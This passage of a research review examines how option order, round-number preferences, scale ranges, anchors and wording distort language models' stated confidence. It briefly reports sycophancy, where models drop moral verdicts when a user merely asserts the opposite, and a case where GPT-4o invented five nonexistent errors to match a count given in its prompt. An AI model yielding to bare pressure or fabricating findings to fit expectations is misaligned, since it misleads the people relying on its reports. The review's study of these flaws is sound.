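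| Most common answer in the four orders | Original: accuracy | Original: confidence | Retrained: accuracy | Retrained: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 98.7% | 93.8 | 98.3% | 90.8 |
| Changes with the order | 42.0% | 84.8 | 45.0% | 62.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 4.4% | 88.9 | 6.0% | 69.4 |

When the original model's answer changed with the order, it was right only 42% of the time but still reported 85% confidence. Compared with questions it reliably got right, its accuracy was 57 points lower, but its confidence was only 9 points lower. Some of these answers may have changed by chance, since the most common answer out of five is not very stable when the model is uncertain, but an uncertain model should not report 85% confidence in either case. The main fault in these confidence numbers is that they change too little when the model is uncertain, and a user who checked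 only for unwanted changes would miss it.

Small shifts in confidence can still matter when most reports lie close to a user's threshold. The average spread is also a poor guide to the largest shifts, because large shifts on a few questions and none on the rest could produce the same average as small shifts on every question.

### Strong models on the LSAT

Shuffling the answer options seems to have little effect on strong models when they can answer the questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test, which has five options per question. Six were leading models of 2025 or close to it, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and two were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On 1,037 questions from older tests, shuffling did not significantly change any model's accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%,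 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 56.7% to 57.5%.

Unchanged accuracy after the options are shuffled is weak evidence that order has no effect. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that favours A gains on some questions and loses on about as many others. Ku partly addressed this problem by also checking how often each model chose each letter, and found that the choices did not differ significantly from an even spread.

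The counts for individual questions differ much more between models. Shuffling changed whether the six larger models answered correctly on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. For the two small models, the figures were 30% and 25%, with about as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong. Ku takes this balance as a sign that the small models were answering randomly rather than favoring some position. Their inconsistency without shuffling supports that reading. When Ku asked each question five times in the same order, the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of questions, compared with 89% to 95% for the larger ones.

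Satisficing theory would predict that order matters less when a model reasons for longer. Ku's results are consistent with this but don't test it, because Ku never shuffled the options with reasoning switched off. The two small models also reasoned at length before answering, but their answers were still unstable. Stability seems to depend more on whether a model can solve the problem than on whether it writes out an attempt.

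### Instability as evidence about knowledge

These results are consistent with each other if order decides only the close calls. In the earlier example of a model choosing between two options, *k* is the strength of the model's knowledge and position shifts the score by 0.5 either way. If the model always picks the more probable option, swapping the two changes its choice only when *k* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Without the position effect, the model would give each option a probability between 38% and 62% in that range. Position therefore causes the flips in such a model, but only where its knowledge is weak.

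An order effect therefore distorts any single answer, but an answer that changes across several orders is evidence that the model is uncertain. This evidence is weaker when the position effect is stronger. If the last position added 3 instead of 0.5, the model would flip even on questions where its knowledge gave one option a probability of 95%, so a flip would reveal little about what it knew. Flips are most informative in models with only a slight position preference, although such models also flip less often.

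The extreme case is a question to which the model has no answer, such as one about its household. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, in which the U.S. Census Bureau asks people about themselves and their households. The order and letters of the options governed the models' answers. For example, they tended to choose whichever option had the letter A. When the researchers randomised the order to remove these biases, the answers of models of every size were spread almost evenly over the options.

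Social pressure also has its largest effect on close calls. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral scenarios. After the model gave its verdict, a user asserted the opposite without giving an argument. Pooled over ten of the models, a fairly confident assertion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on scenarios where the model's 21 earlier answers had been divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. Social pressure is different from option order, but the result suggests that the effect of any irrelevant feature depends on how settled the answer is.

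Huang and Zhang found that, in the three models most swayed by a stated opinion, about half of the total effect came from scenarios on which all the earlier answers had agreed. The answer in each of these scenarios was less likely to change, but there were many more of them. Similarly, even if changing the option order flips answers to uncertain questions far more often, a large share of the flips on an easy test may come from questions the model usually gets right.

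Giving the same answer in every option order is weaker evidence of knowledge than changing answers is of a lack of it, because reordering can't distinguish knowledge from a consistent mistake. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, it stated 89% confidence, and the probe also gave these answers a high score, 67% on average. Most of the errors that strong models make may be of this kind. On the LSAT questions they missed, the larger models Ku tested typically gave the same wrong answer five times out of five.

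A common remedy for order effects is to ask each question in an order and its reverse, multiply the two probabilities for each option, and take the option with the highest product. Ok and colleagues found that this removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average. It also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points, which means that many of the answers that stopped flipping were still wrong. Someone who applies this remedy should first record which answers flip, because a flip is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, and the remedy can hide it.

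Rotating the options can replace sampling agreement when a model gives the same answer on every repeat. It takes about as much computation, since a four-option question needs four runs, and it introduces variation that random token sampling does not. But the closed GPT models above changed their answers about as often when a question was repeated as when its options were reordered, so for such models the two methods may largely measure the same thing.

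### Reversing the labels

The order of confidence labels could change a model's rating without changing its answer or how much it knows. Suppose a model must choose among five labels running from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". A tendency to choose later labels, which researchers call recency, would raise its reported confidence with this list and lower it with the reversed list. A tendency to choose earlier labels, called primacy, would do the opposite.

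The best evidence that the order of options affects models' answers comes from attitude scales. All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last option. When the researchers reversed a list, each label kept its number, so "very important" was option 1 both at the top of the original list and at the bottom of the reversed one. The models chose it more often at the bottom. Its position must have mattered, because a preference for the number 1 can't explain the difference.

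The comparison is imperfect because "Don't know" came last in the original list and first in the reversed one, so the top and bottom of the scale did not simply change places. Reversal is also a weaker test than rotation because it barely moves the options near the middle.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, put 193 questions from the World Values Survey to Phi-3-mini, sampled 500 answers to each, and reversed the list of options for half the samples. They converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 that followed the original order. When the model played the part of an American, its average answer was 0.47 with the original list and 0.26 with the reversed one. Across ten such roles, reversing the list shifted the average by 0.17 to 0.23, always towards the options listed later. In versions of the model that other researchers had trained on posts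 from particular groups of Reddit users, the shift ranged from 0.13 to 0.30.

A shift of 0.20 is large, since it is almost the distance between neighboring labels on a list of five evenly spaced ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that the model's small size may be partly responsible, and larger models were generally steadier in the study by Rupprecht and colleagues.

The experiments in *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models* are somewhat closer to confidence ratings, because they ask for judgments of similarity rather than attitudes. In five experiments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, answers depended on the order and labels of the response options. The wording of the question and a request to justify the answer changed the size of these biases. GPT-4's results differed from GPT-3's but were not always better.

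The effect of option order could be weaker or stronger for confidence ratings than for questions about values. A model may have little basis for saying how important family is to it, but it has some basis for rating its own answer, if Kumaran and colleagues are right that it stores an assessment as the answer ends. However, order matters when a model has no clear preference between options, and neighbouring confidence labels are close in meaning by design. A model could be certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still have no firm preference between "very likely" and "almost certain". The order of the labels could then affect its rating even on questions where the order of the answer options would not affect its answer.

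Asking for a number from 0 to 100 avoids a list of labels, although the instructions still have to mention one end of the scale first. Where a list is necessary, presenting it in both orders and averaging the results, as Williams and colleagues did, cancels a constant bias towards one end of the list. If the bias is strong, the average can mislead. A model that always chose the last label would score 1 in one order and 0 in the other, and its average of 0.5 would look like moderate confidence. The difference between the two scores is therefore worth reporting with the average.

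### Before the answer or after it

A model asked for its confidence before it answers is predicting whether it will succeed, while a model asked afterward is rating an answer it has already given. These are different tasks, so a change in the number between them need not be an artifact.

What a model has already written influences what it writes next. Huang and Zhang placed an answer in the conversation as if the model had just given it, then asked again without any pushback. They chose answers that the model gave in only a minority of its own attempts. When asked again, the model returned to its usual answer only about half as often as it gave that answer in a fresh attempt, and about 40% as often when the planted answer came with a rationale. A model may therefore already be inclined to stand by its answer when it rates it. This would tend to make confidence stated after the answer higher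 than confidence stated before it, but the experiment measured verdicts, not confidence.

Xi and colleagues found that in 7,818 of 34,156 replies to factual questions (about 23%), Qwen mentioned a confidence number while reasoning and then stated another after its answer. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in only 42 of those replies, or 0.5%. The model may simply have repeated the first number, which was in its context when it wrote the second, so these figures don't prove that the number's position makes no difference.

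Training can also widen the gap between the two numbers. When Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, a method that trains only the final number, on the same model, the gap exceeded 20 points in 28% of the replies that contained both numbers. In a typical case, the model ended its reasoning with a confidence of about 60% and then reported 20%. The close agreement in the original model is thus a tendency of that model, not a consequence of having a single underlying level of confidence.

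Batching requests in one conversation raises the same difficulty, since each new rating comes after the model's earlier ones. To test whether position itself affects the rating, a researcher would have to ask for each rating in a separate conversation, where the model has no earlier rating to copy.

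## Round numbers, scale ranges and anchors

Even if a model's confidence number barely changes when the answer options are reordered, it may still depend on the request. The request names a scale, and in surveys the range and numbering of a scale affect the answers. Any other numbers in the request could act as anchors. Models also tend to give round numbers, as people do, and this is the easiest of the three influences to see.

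### A few favourite numbers

Dai and Wang gave six models 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Favourite value | Share of reports | Share of top three values | Different values used | Accuracy at favourite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
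| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 71% |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of the reports, although they are only 21% of the possible values.

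When models reported their favourite value, their accuracy was 10 to 29 points below it. Dai and Wang take this as a sign that the favourite is a default output, but ordinary overconfidence would produce the same shortfall. A more useful test is whether models are right more often when they report the favourite. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU barely differed, at 82% on all the questions and 83% on those where it reported 100. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 85% on all the questions and 89% on those where it reported 95.

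*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows the same clustering in a different task, where Qwen3-32B labeled film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values on the whole dataset, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95. Results were similar with three other datasets, another model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a scale from 0 to 9.

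The clustering also persisted when Merdjanovska and colleagues let the models reason before answering. If rounding were a way to save effort, reasoning should have reduced the clustering, so the result fits better with a pattern learned from text. However, turning reasoning on is a cruder test than varying its length.

According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people treat multiples of five as approximations, so readers may take a model's confidence score of 95 to mean "somewhere in the mid-nineties".

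### Thresholds, rankings and digit weighting

When a model's confidence reports cluster on a few values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, a user of Qwen3-32B could reject the least confident 23.6% of the labels and have 97.9% accuracy on the rest, or reject 39.7% and have 98.7%, with no threshold in between. A user who needed 98% accuracy would have to reject another 16% of the labels, even though the lower threshold fell only 0.1 percentage points short.

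Clustering can also reverse the ranking of confidence methods. A common score is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. A method whose confidence numbers cluster gives only a few points on this curve, and researchers often join them with straight lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps instead, which hold the accuracy at its last value until the next real threshold.

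Drawing straight lines between points on the curve can inflate the area under it, as happens with the model that always reports 95. Suppose that model is right 70% of the time. Its user can either keep every answer, with 70% accuracy, or reject every answer, where accuracy is set to 100% by convention. A straight line between these two points gives an area of 0.85, as if rejecting more answers steadily improved the accuracy of the rest. Drawing the curve in steps gives an area of 0.70.

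The choice made a large difference to the methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues compared on Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement (four samples) | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Verbalized confidence for two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four verbalized confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
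| Token confidence | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Sampling agreement fell from first place to last because four samples can produce only a few different scores. Random confidence numbers scored 0.652 in the same tests, which suggests an average accuracy of about 65%. A constant confidence number would therefore have scored about 0.83 with straight-line interpolation and beaten all five methods.

To get more distinct values from a single reply, Merdjanovska and colleagues weight the printed digits by their probabilities. This resembles the digit average described earlier but uses both digits:

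$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose a model prints 95 as its confidence. If it gave the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the weighted tens value is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87. If it gave the units digit 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the weighted units value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. The weighted confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. This is an approximation, because the units probabilities were computed after the model had printed 9 and might differ if it had printed 8.

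On SST-2 the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, the area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. AUROC gives half credit for a tie, so this small gain suggests that the finer numbers add little information about which answers are right and mainly give users more thresholds to choose from.

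The method requires token probabilities, and the two-digit formula cannot represent 100, the value that two of the six models Dai and Wang tested gave most often.

### Ranges that don't suit round numbers

Round numbers have an obvious place on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is the middle and 100 is the top. Dai and Wang therefore tried ranges with awkward limits, always telling the model that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. The table compares the share of reports that were multiples of five with the share expected if a model used every value equally often:

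| Scale | Multiples of five on the scale | Expected share | Observed share, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 21 of 101 | 21% | 89–97% |
| 0 to 97 | 20 of 98 | 20% | 85–94% |
| 0 to 73 | 15 of 74 | 20% | 71–83% |
| 14 to 86 | 15 of 73 | 21% | 69–80% |
| 7 to 79 | 14 of 73 | 19% | 70–81% |
| 3 to 38 | 7 of 36 | 19% | 58–68% |

Even on the scale from 3 to 38, where a model should report 36 to express 95% confidence, the models reported multiples of five about three times as often as chance would predict. Between 9% and 21% of the replies were clearly outside the scale's range.

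Dai and Wang included the scale from 0 to 97 because it is almost the same as the standard one. They found slightly fewer round numbers and slightly worse separation of right answers from wrong ones, and concluded that 100 is a particularly strong anchor. On the standard scale, Gemini reported the maximum, 100, for 68% of its answers. On the scale from 0 to 97, 94% of its reports were multiples of five, so it reported the maximum at most 6% of the time, although the instructions defined 97 as absolute certainty.

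In another set of tests, Dai and Wang kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. A model that followed the new scale would shrink the spread of its usual reports in proportion, while a model that ignored it would give the same numbers as before. GPT-5.2 did neither when the scale started at 60. The middle 90% of its reports spanned 12.4 points on the standard scale, which would shrink to about 5 points on the new one, but the actual span was about 3. All six models bunched their reports more tightly than the new scale required.

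Models' confidence numbers depend partly on what the scale means. Dai and Wang reversed the labels for GPT-5.2, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. The model's score for separating right answers from wrong ones on MMLU fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. If it had kept printing 95 after its most confident answers, the score would have fallen much further.

The probabilities that models assign to possible confidence numbers show the same preference. On MMLU with the standard scale, multiples of five had 92% of the probability among the most likely confidence tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, the shares were 67% and 70%. The clusters are therefore not just a result of always picking the most probable number. When Dai and Wang had GPT-5.2 draw its tokens at random, 88% of its reports were still multiples of five.

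Dai and Wang attribute the preference for round numbers to how often each number appears in training text. As evidence, they cite a correlation of more than 0.9 between the probabilities a model gives round numbers and the share of round numbers it prints. But the printed numbers come from these probabilities, so the two would correlate whatever the cause of the preference. A better test would compare a model's preferences with actual counts of numbers in its training text.

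### Is a scale from 0 to 20 better?

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They compared five scales using meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise.

The theory's basic measure is d′. To calculate it, researchers take the share of signals that the observer detects (the hit rate, *H*) and the share of noise that the observer mistakes for a signal (the false-alarm rate, *F*). They convert each share to a position on the normal curve and subtract:

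$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2, while one who can't tell signal from noise has a d′ of 0.

Meta-d′ measures how well an observer's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. In the standard method, it is the d′ an ideal observer would need for its confidence ratings to separate right from wrong answers as well as the real ratings do. Researchers divide meta-d′ by the observer's actual d′ to get the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information that went into the answers.

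Dai and Wang use a simpler calculation. They convert each reported confidence to a scale from 0 to 1 and count it as high if it exceeds 0.9. *H* is the share of right answers that have high confidence, *F* is the share of wrong answers that have high confidence, and meta-d′ is Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*). If 90% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones had high confidence, meta-d′ would be 1.28 + 0.39 = 1.67.

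Averaged over the six models and an older one, Llama 3 8B, the results favoured the scale from 0 to 20:

| Scale | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Values that count as high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 19 and 20 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 46 to 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 91 to 100 |

The poor results for the coarse scales may come partly from the cut-off for high confidence. As the last column shows, only the top value counts as high on the two coarsest scales. A model with 92% confidence would probably report 9 out of 10, which counts as low, but the same confidence reported as 92 out of 100 counts as high.

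The comparison between 0 to 20 and 0 to 100 is less affected, because models rarely report 91 to 94, so high confidence starts at about 95% on both scales. But the cut-off could still matter, because at 0.95 neither 19 out of 20 nor 95 out of 100, the number GPT-5.2 reports most often, would still count as high. Dai and Wang say they used both cut-offs but give only one set of results. AUROC needs no cut-off, but they report it only for the standard scale.

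The cut-off also complicates the results for the scales with a raised bottom. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 on the standard scale to 0.69 on the scale from 60 to 100, where a report has to be at least 97 to count as high confidence. A model that gave the same numbers on both scales would have the same AUROC but a different meta-d′, because its 95s would count as high confidence on the standard scale and low confidence on the 60 to 100 scale.

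A more basic problem with the M-ratio is that Dai and Wang calculate d′ from confidence reports, while the standard method uses only the answers. Their formula for d′ has the same form as their formula for meta-d′, so with the same cut-off the ratio would always be 1. Dividing their meta-d′ values by their M-ratios on the standard scale gives a d′ of about 1.9 or 2.0 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. In a two-choice task, these accuracies would correspond to d′ values of 0.9 and 1.8. The M-ratio here is therefore roughly half of meta-d′ and does not correct for each model's accuracy.

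Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Gemini reported a confidence of 100 on 66% of the MMLU questions and was right on 83% of those, compared with 82% overall, so most of its wrong answers had the highest possible confidence. Its AUROC on MMLU therefore can't have been above about 0.58, even if its other confidence numbers separated right from wrong perfectly. Similar calculations give maximums of 0.63 for GSM8K and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79, which is higher than all three maximums.

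The GSM8K accuracy that Dai and Wang report is another reason for doubt. GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, although the prompt asked for step-by-step solutions. In the 2023 study by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 93.6% on problems from the same collection. Such low scores for newer models suggest a fault in how the researchers ran the experiment or marked the answers. If they marked some right answers as wrong, the models' overconfidence would look worse than it was.

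The improvement in calibration on the 0–20 scale seems to come mostly from the choice of bins. With equal-width bins, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 on the standard scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, it was 0.051 and 0.048.

There seems to be no direct replication of the 0 to 20 result, and related studies have mixed results. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B did better on MMLU with a scale from 0 to 10 than with one from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang found almost no difference between these scales for the same model, with M-ratios of 0.70 and 0.71, but the earlier study was about calibration.

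*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the scales 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100%, and different wordings of the confidence request. Its stability score was 0.913 when the confidence request varied, compared with 0.986 when other parts of the prompt varied. This shows that the form of the request affects the confidence number, but it doesn't separate the effect of scale from that of wording or show which scale is best.

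The closest test of a shorter scale gave less favourable results. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models probability problems with exact answers. On smaller scales, the models' answers matched a percentage in the prompt much less often, but they were further from the correct probabilities. Some extra error is unavoidable on a coarse scale. A scale with steps of 5%, for example, can't express 8.33%, the correct answer to one of the problems. Jhang also warns that fewer matches don't necessarily mean less copying, because the number in the prompt may be harder to express on the smaller scale. The models were estimating the probability of events in a problem, not their confidence in their own answers, so the results don't refute Dai and Wang's recommendation.

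There is little reason to expect a large benefit from switching to a 0 to 20 scale. Even if the published figures are right, the average gain in meta-d′ over the standard scale is 0.08, while models differ by up to 0.62 on the standard scale. The shorter scale did spread the reports more evenly. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's reports, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. More variety would give a user more thresholds, but it would be useful only if the additional differences reflected the chance of being right.

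### Telling a model how confident to be

Another way to test whether a model can use confidence numbers meaningfully is to put the number in the instructions. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini questions with numerical answers, such as how many doses of an oral typhoid vaccine doctors recommend. The instructions asked for a lower and an upper bound that contained the answer with 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% confidence.

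A model that followed this instruction would give wider intervals when it had to be more certain. If its uncertainty had the shape of a normal curve, its 95% interval would be 2.3 times as wide as its 60% interval. A well-calibrated model's intervals would contain the answer 95% of the time at one level and 60% at the other. GPT-4o mini's intervals instead did about equally well at both levels:

| Questions | Intervals containing the answer at 60% | Intervals containing the answer at 95% |
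|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17.0% | 21.1% |
| Medicine | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| MMLU | 68.9% | 67.1% |

When GPT-4o mini reasoned first, its intervals contained the answer more often, but the required confidence level still made little difference. On MMLU, the share of intervals containing the answer rose to 81.2% at the 60% level and 79.6% at the 95% level.

Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the required confidence and the length of the interval. This is weaker evidence than the table because they pooled answers ranging from single digits to trillions, so a few enormous intervals could hide a consistent widening of the rest. The share of intervals that contain the answer doesn't have this problem.

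These two models evidently couldn't produce a suitable interval for a required confidence level. They might still have been able to rate an answer they had already given. Both are several generations old, so the result may not apply to current models.

### Anchors in factual estimates

A prompt can contain numbers besides those in the scale. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested whether such numbers act as anchors, using a two-step procedure from psychology. They first asked the model whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Then, in the same conversation, they asked for the quantity itself. They ran each of 60 questions 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one.

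They measured the effect by how far the estimates moved relative to the distance between the anchors:

$$\text{anchor index} = \left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

If anchors of 500 and 2,500 led to median estimates of 900 and 1,700, the index would be 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. By this standard, GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of the questions and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 32%.

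The comparison question may give the model a reason to change its estimate. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords could be hinting that the true number is near 2,500, just as the categories in the television survey suggested typical viewing times. Huang and colleagues also tested numbers that had nothing to do with the question. Before asking for the weight of a pelican, for example, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on 114. These unrelated numbers affected GPT-4o on 13% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 15%.

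This second measure is less convincing because it records how far the estimate changed, not whether it moved towards the anchor. Answers also vary from run to run, so the average change would be above zero even if the anchor had no effect. Huang and colleagues also required a statistically significant difference, but that doesn't establish the direction either.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical options. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine, which contained a low number, a high number or, in the control version, a string of Xs. They averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options to remove position effects. In all four models, low numbers moved the average estimate down and high numbers moved it up. The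 shifts were largest in the chat-tuned Qwen model, where low numbers lowered the estimate by 14% of the range of options and high numbers raised it by 20%. In the chat-tuned Llama model, the shifts were 6% and 2%.

To find out how the anchor affects the answer inside the model, Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between the model's components by how much they contributed to the effect. They kept the top-ranked connections as they were in the control run, replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run, and measured how much of the control behaviour returned. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and connections chosen using one kind of anchor worked nearly as well for the other. So a single pathway seems to carry much of the effect of both low and high anchors.

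This pathway is in different places in different models. Huang and colleagues traced anchoring to the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Owusu and colleagues also found it in the earlier part of the Llama models. In the Qwen models, it was in the middle and later layers. Chat tuning changed which connections mattered most, so a fix developed for one version of a model may not work for another.

A model's susceptibility to anchors seems to depend more on its confidence than on whether its answer is right. Owusu and colleagues cite Owusu and Feldman (2026), who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. "Confidence" here means the model's probabilities, not a number it reports. Similarly, option order mostly changed answers when two options were almost equally probable.

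The evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested were the least affected overall, but they differed from the other models in more than their use of reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring, which suggests that anchoring does not come from a lack of effort. Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring slightly on all five test items, but with so few items the result was not quite statistically significant.

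### Can an anchor move a confidence report?

These experiments all measured answers to questions about the world. No published study seems to have shown that an unrelated number in the prompt changes a model's stated confidence in its own answer. Such an effect is plausible, since stated confidence is also a number and often lacks a firm basis, but we can't infer its size from the effect on factual estimates.

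A related experiment shows that a number in the prompt can almost completely determine the number a model reports. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in short passages. The prompt stated that a passage had exactly two more errors than it really had, or exactly two fewer. This four-error difference changed the reported count by 3.3 to 3.7 errors in the four GPT and Claude models, but by only about 0.2 in the two Gemini models.

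In one case, GPT-4o found one genuine error in a passage when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it repeated that error and invented five more. But telling a model that a passage has exactly six errors is more like giving it an instruction than showing it an unrelated number, and Yang notes that the design can't separate anchoring from imitation or instruction-following.

Harshavardhan's *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* examines a different kind of anchor, the model's own earlier replies. It compares expressed confidence in single answers with that in conversations where a model built on those replies, using 150 questions and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). The changes in confidence differed between models. Because the earlier replies contain arguments and claims as well as any numbers, this is not a test of numerical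 anchoring.

Many confidence requests contain a possible anchor. For example, the prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines a confidence of 70 as "moderately confident". Including that number could pull reports towards 70, or it could help the model use the scale as intended. Dai and Wang's comparison of a 0 to 97 scale with a 0 to 100 scale can't separate these effects, because it changed both the number in the prompt and the meaning of the scale.

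A direct test would put an unrelated number, such as a slot machine result, between the model's answer and the request for confidence. If Kumaran and colleagues are right, an anchor placed there could change only the confidence number the model prints, not the assessment it has already stored.

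## The wording of the request and of the rated answer

A researcher can ask a model to express its confidence as a probability, a phrase or a decision, and can also change how the rated answer is written or who seems to have written it. None of this changes whether the answer is right, so a confidence number that depended only on the model's knowledge would stay about the same.

### Three ways of asking

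In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They pre-registered the study, committing to their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. Each model got 500 questions from each of six sets, three of factual recall and three of mathematics, and expressed its confidence in three formats. One was a whole number from 0 to 100, and another was a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, the model could answer or pass, after being told that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0.

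Formats that measure the same thing should rank the questions in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.247 between the labels and the answer-or-pass choices, 0.126 between the numbers and the labels, and −0.069 between the numbers and the choices.

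The numbers hardly varied, which limited how well they could correlate with the models' choices. Of the 15,000 numeric reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher. If models passed on about 27% of all questions, and all numbers from 90 up are treated as equal, the correlation would have been only about 0.63 even if the models had passed on every question they rated below 90. The pass mark was barely attainable for this pair, so we can conclude little from the miss. But the actual correlation was slightly negative, so the lack of variation can't be the whole explanation.

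The choice of models probably contributed. One of the five models had no chat training and used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". Each correlation is also a single figure for all the models and question sets, so it could hide a model whose confidence ratings agree well across formats.

The answer-or-pass format gives a more direct sign of inconsistency. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect to score *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points by answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above two thirds. At 90% it can expect 0.7 points, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had reported 90 or more. Either they could not apply the scoring rule, which is quite possible for models this small, or their choices didn't depend on the probability they had stated.

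### Reliability and resolution

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with sampling agreement, using the Brier score, the same mean squared difference by which Lin, Hilton and Evans scored GPT-3. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-\bar a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a\,(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

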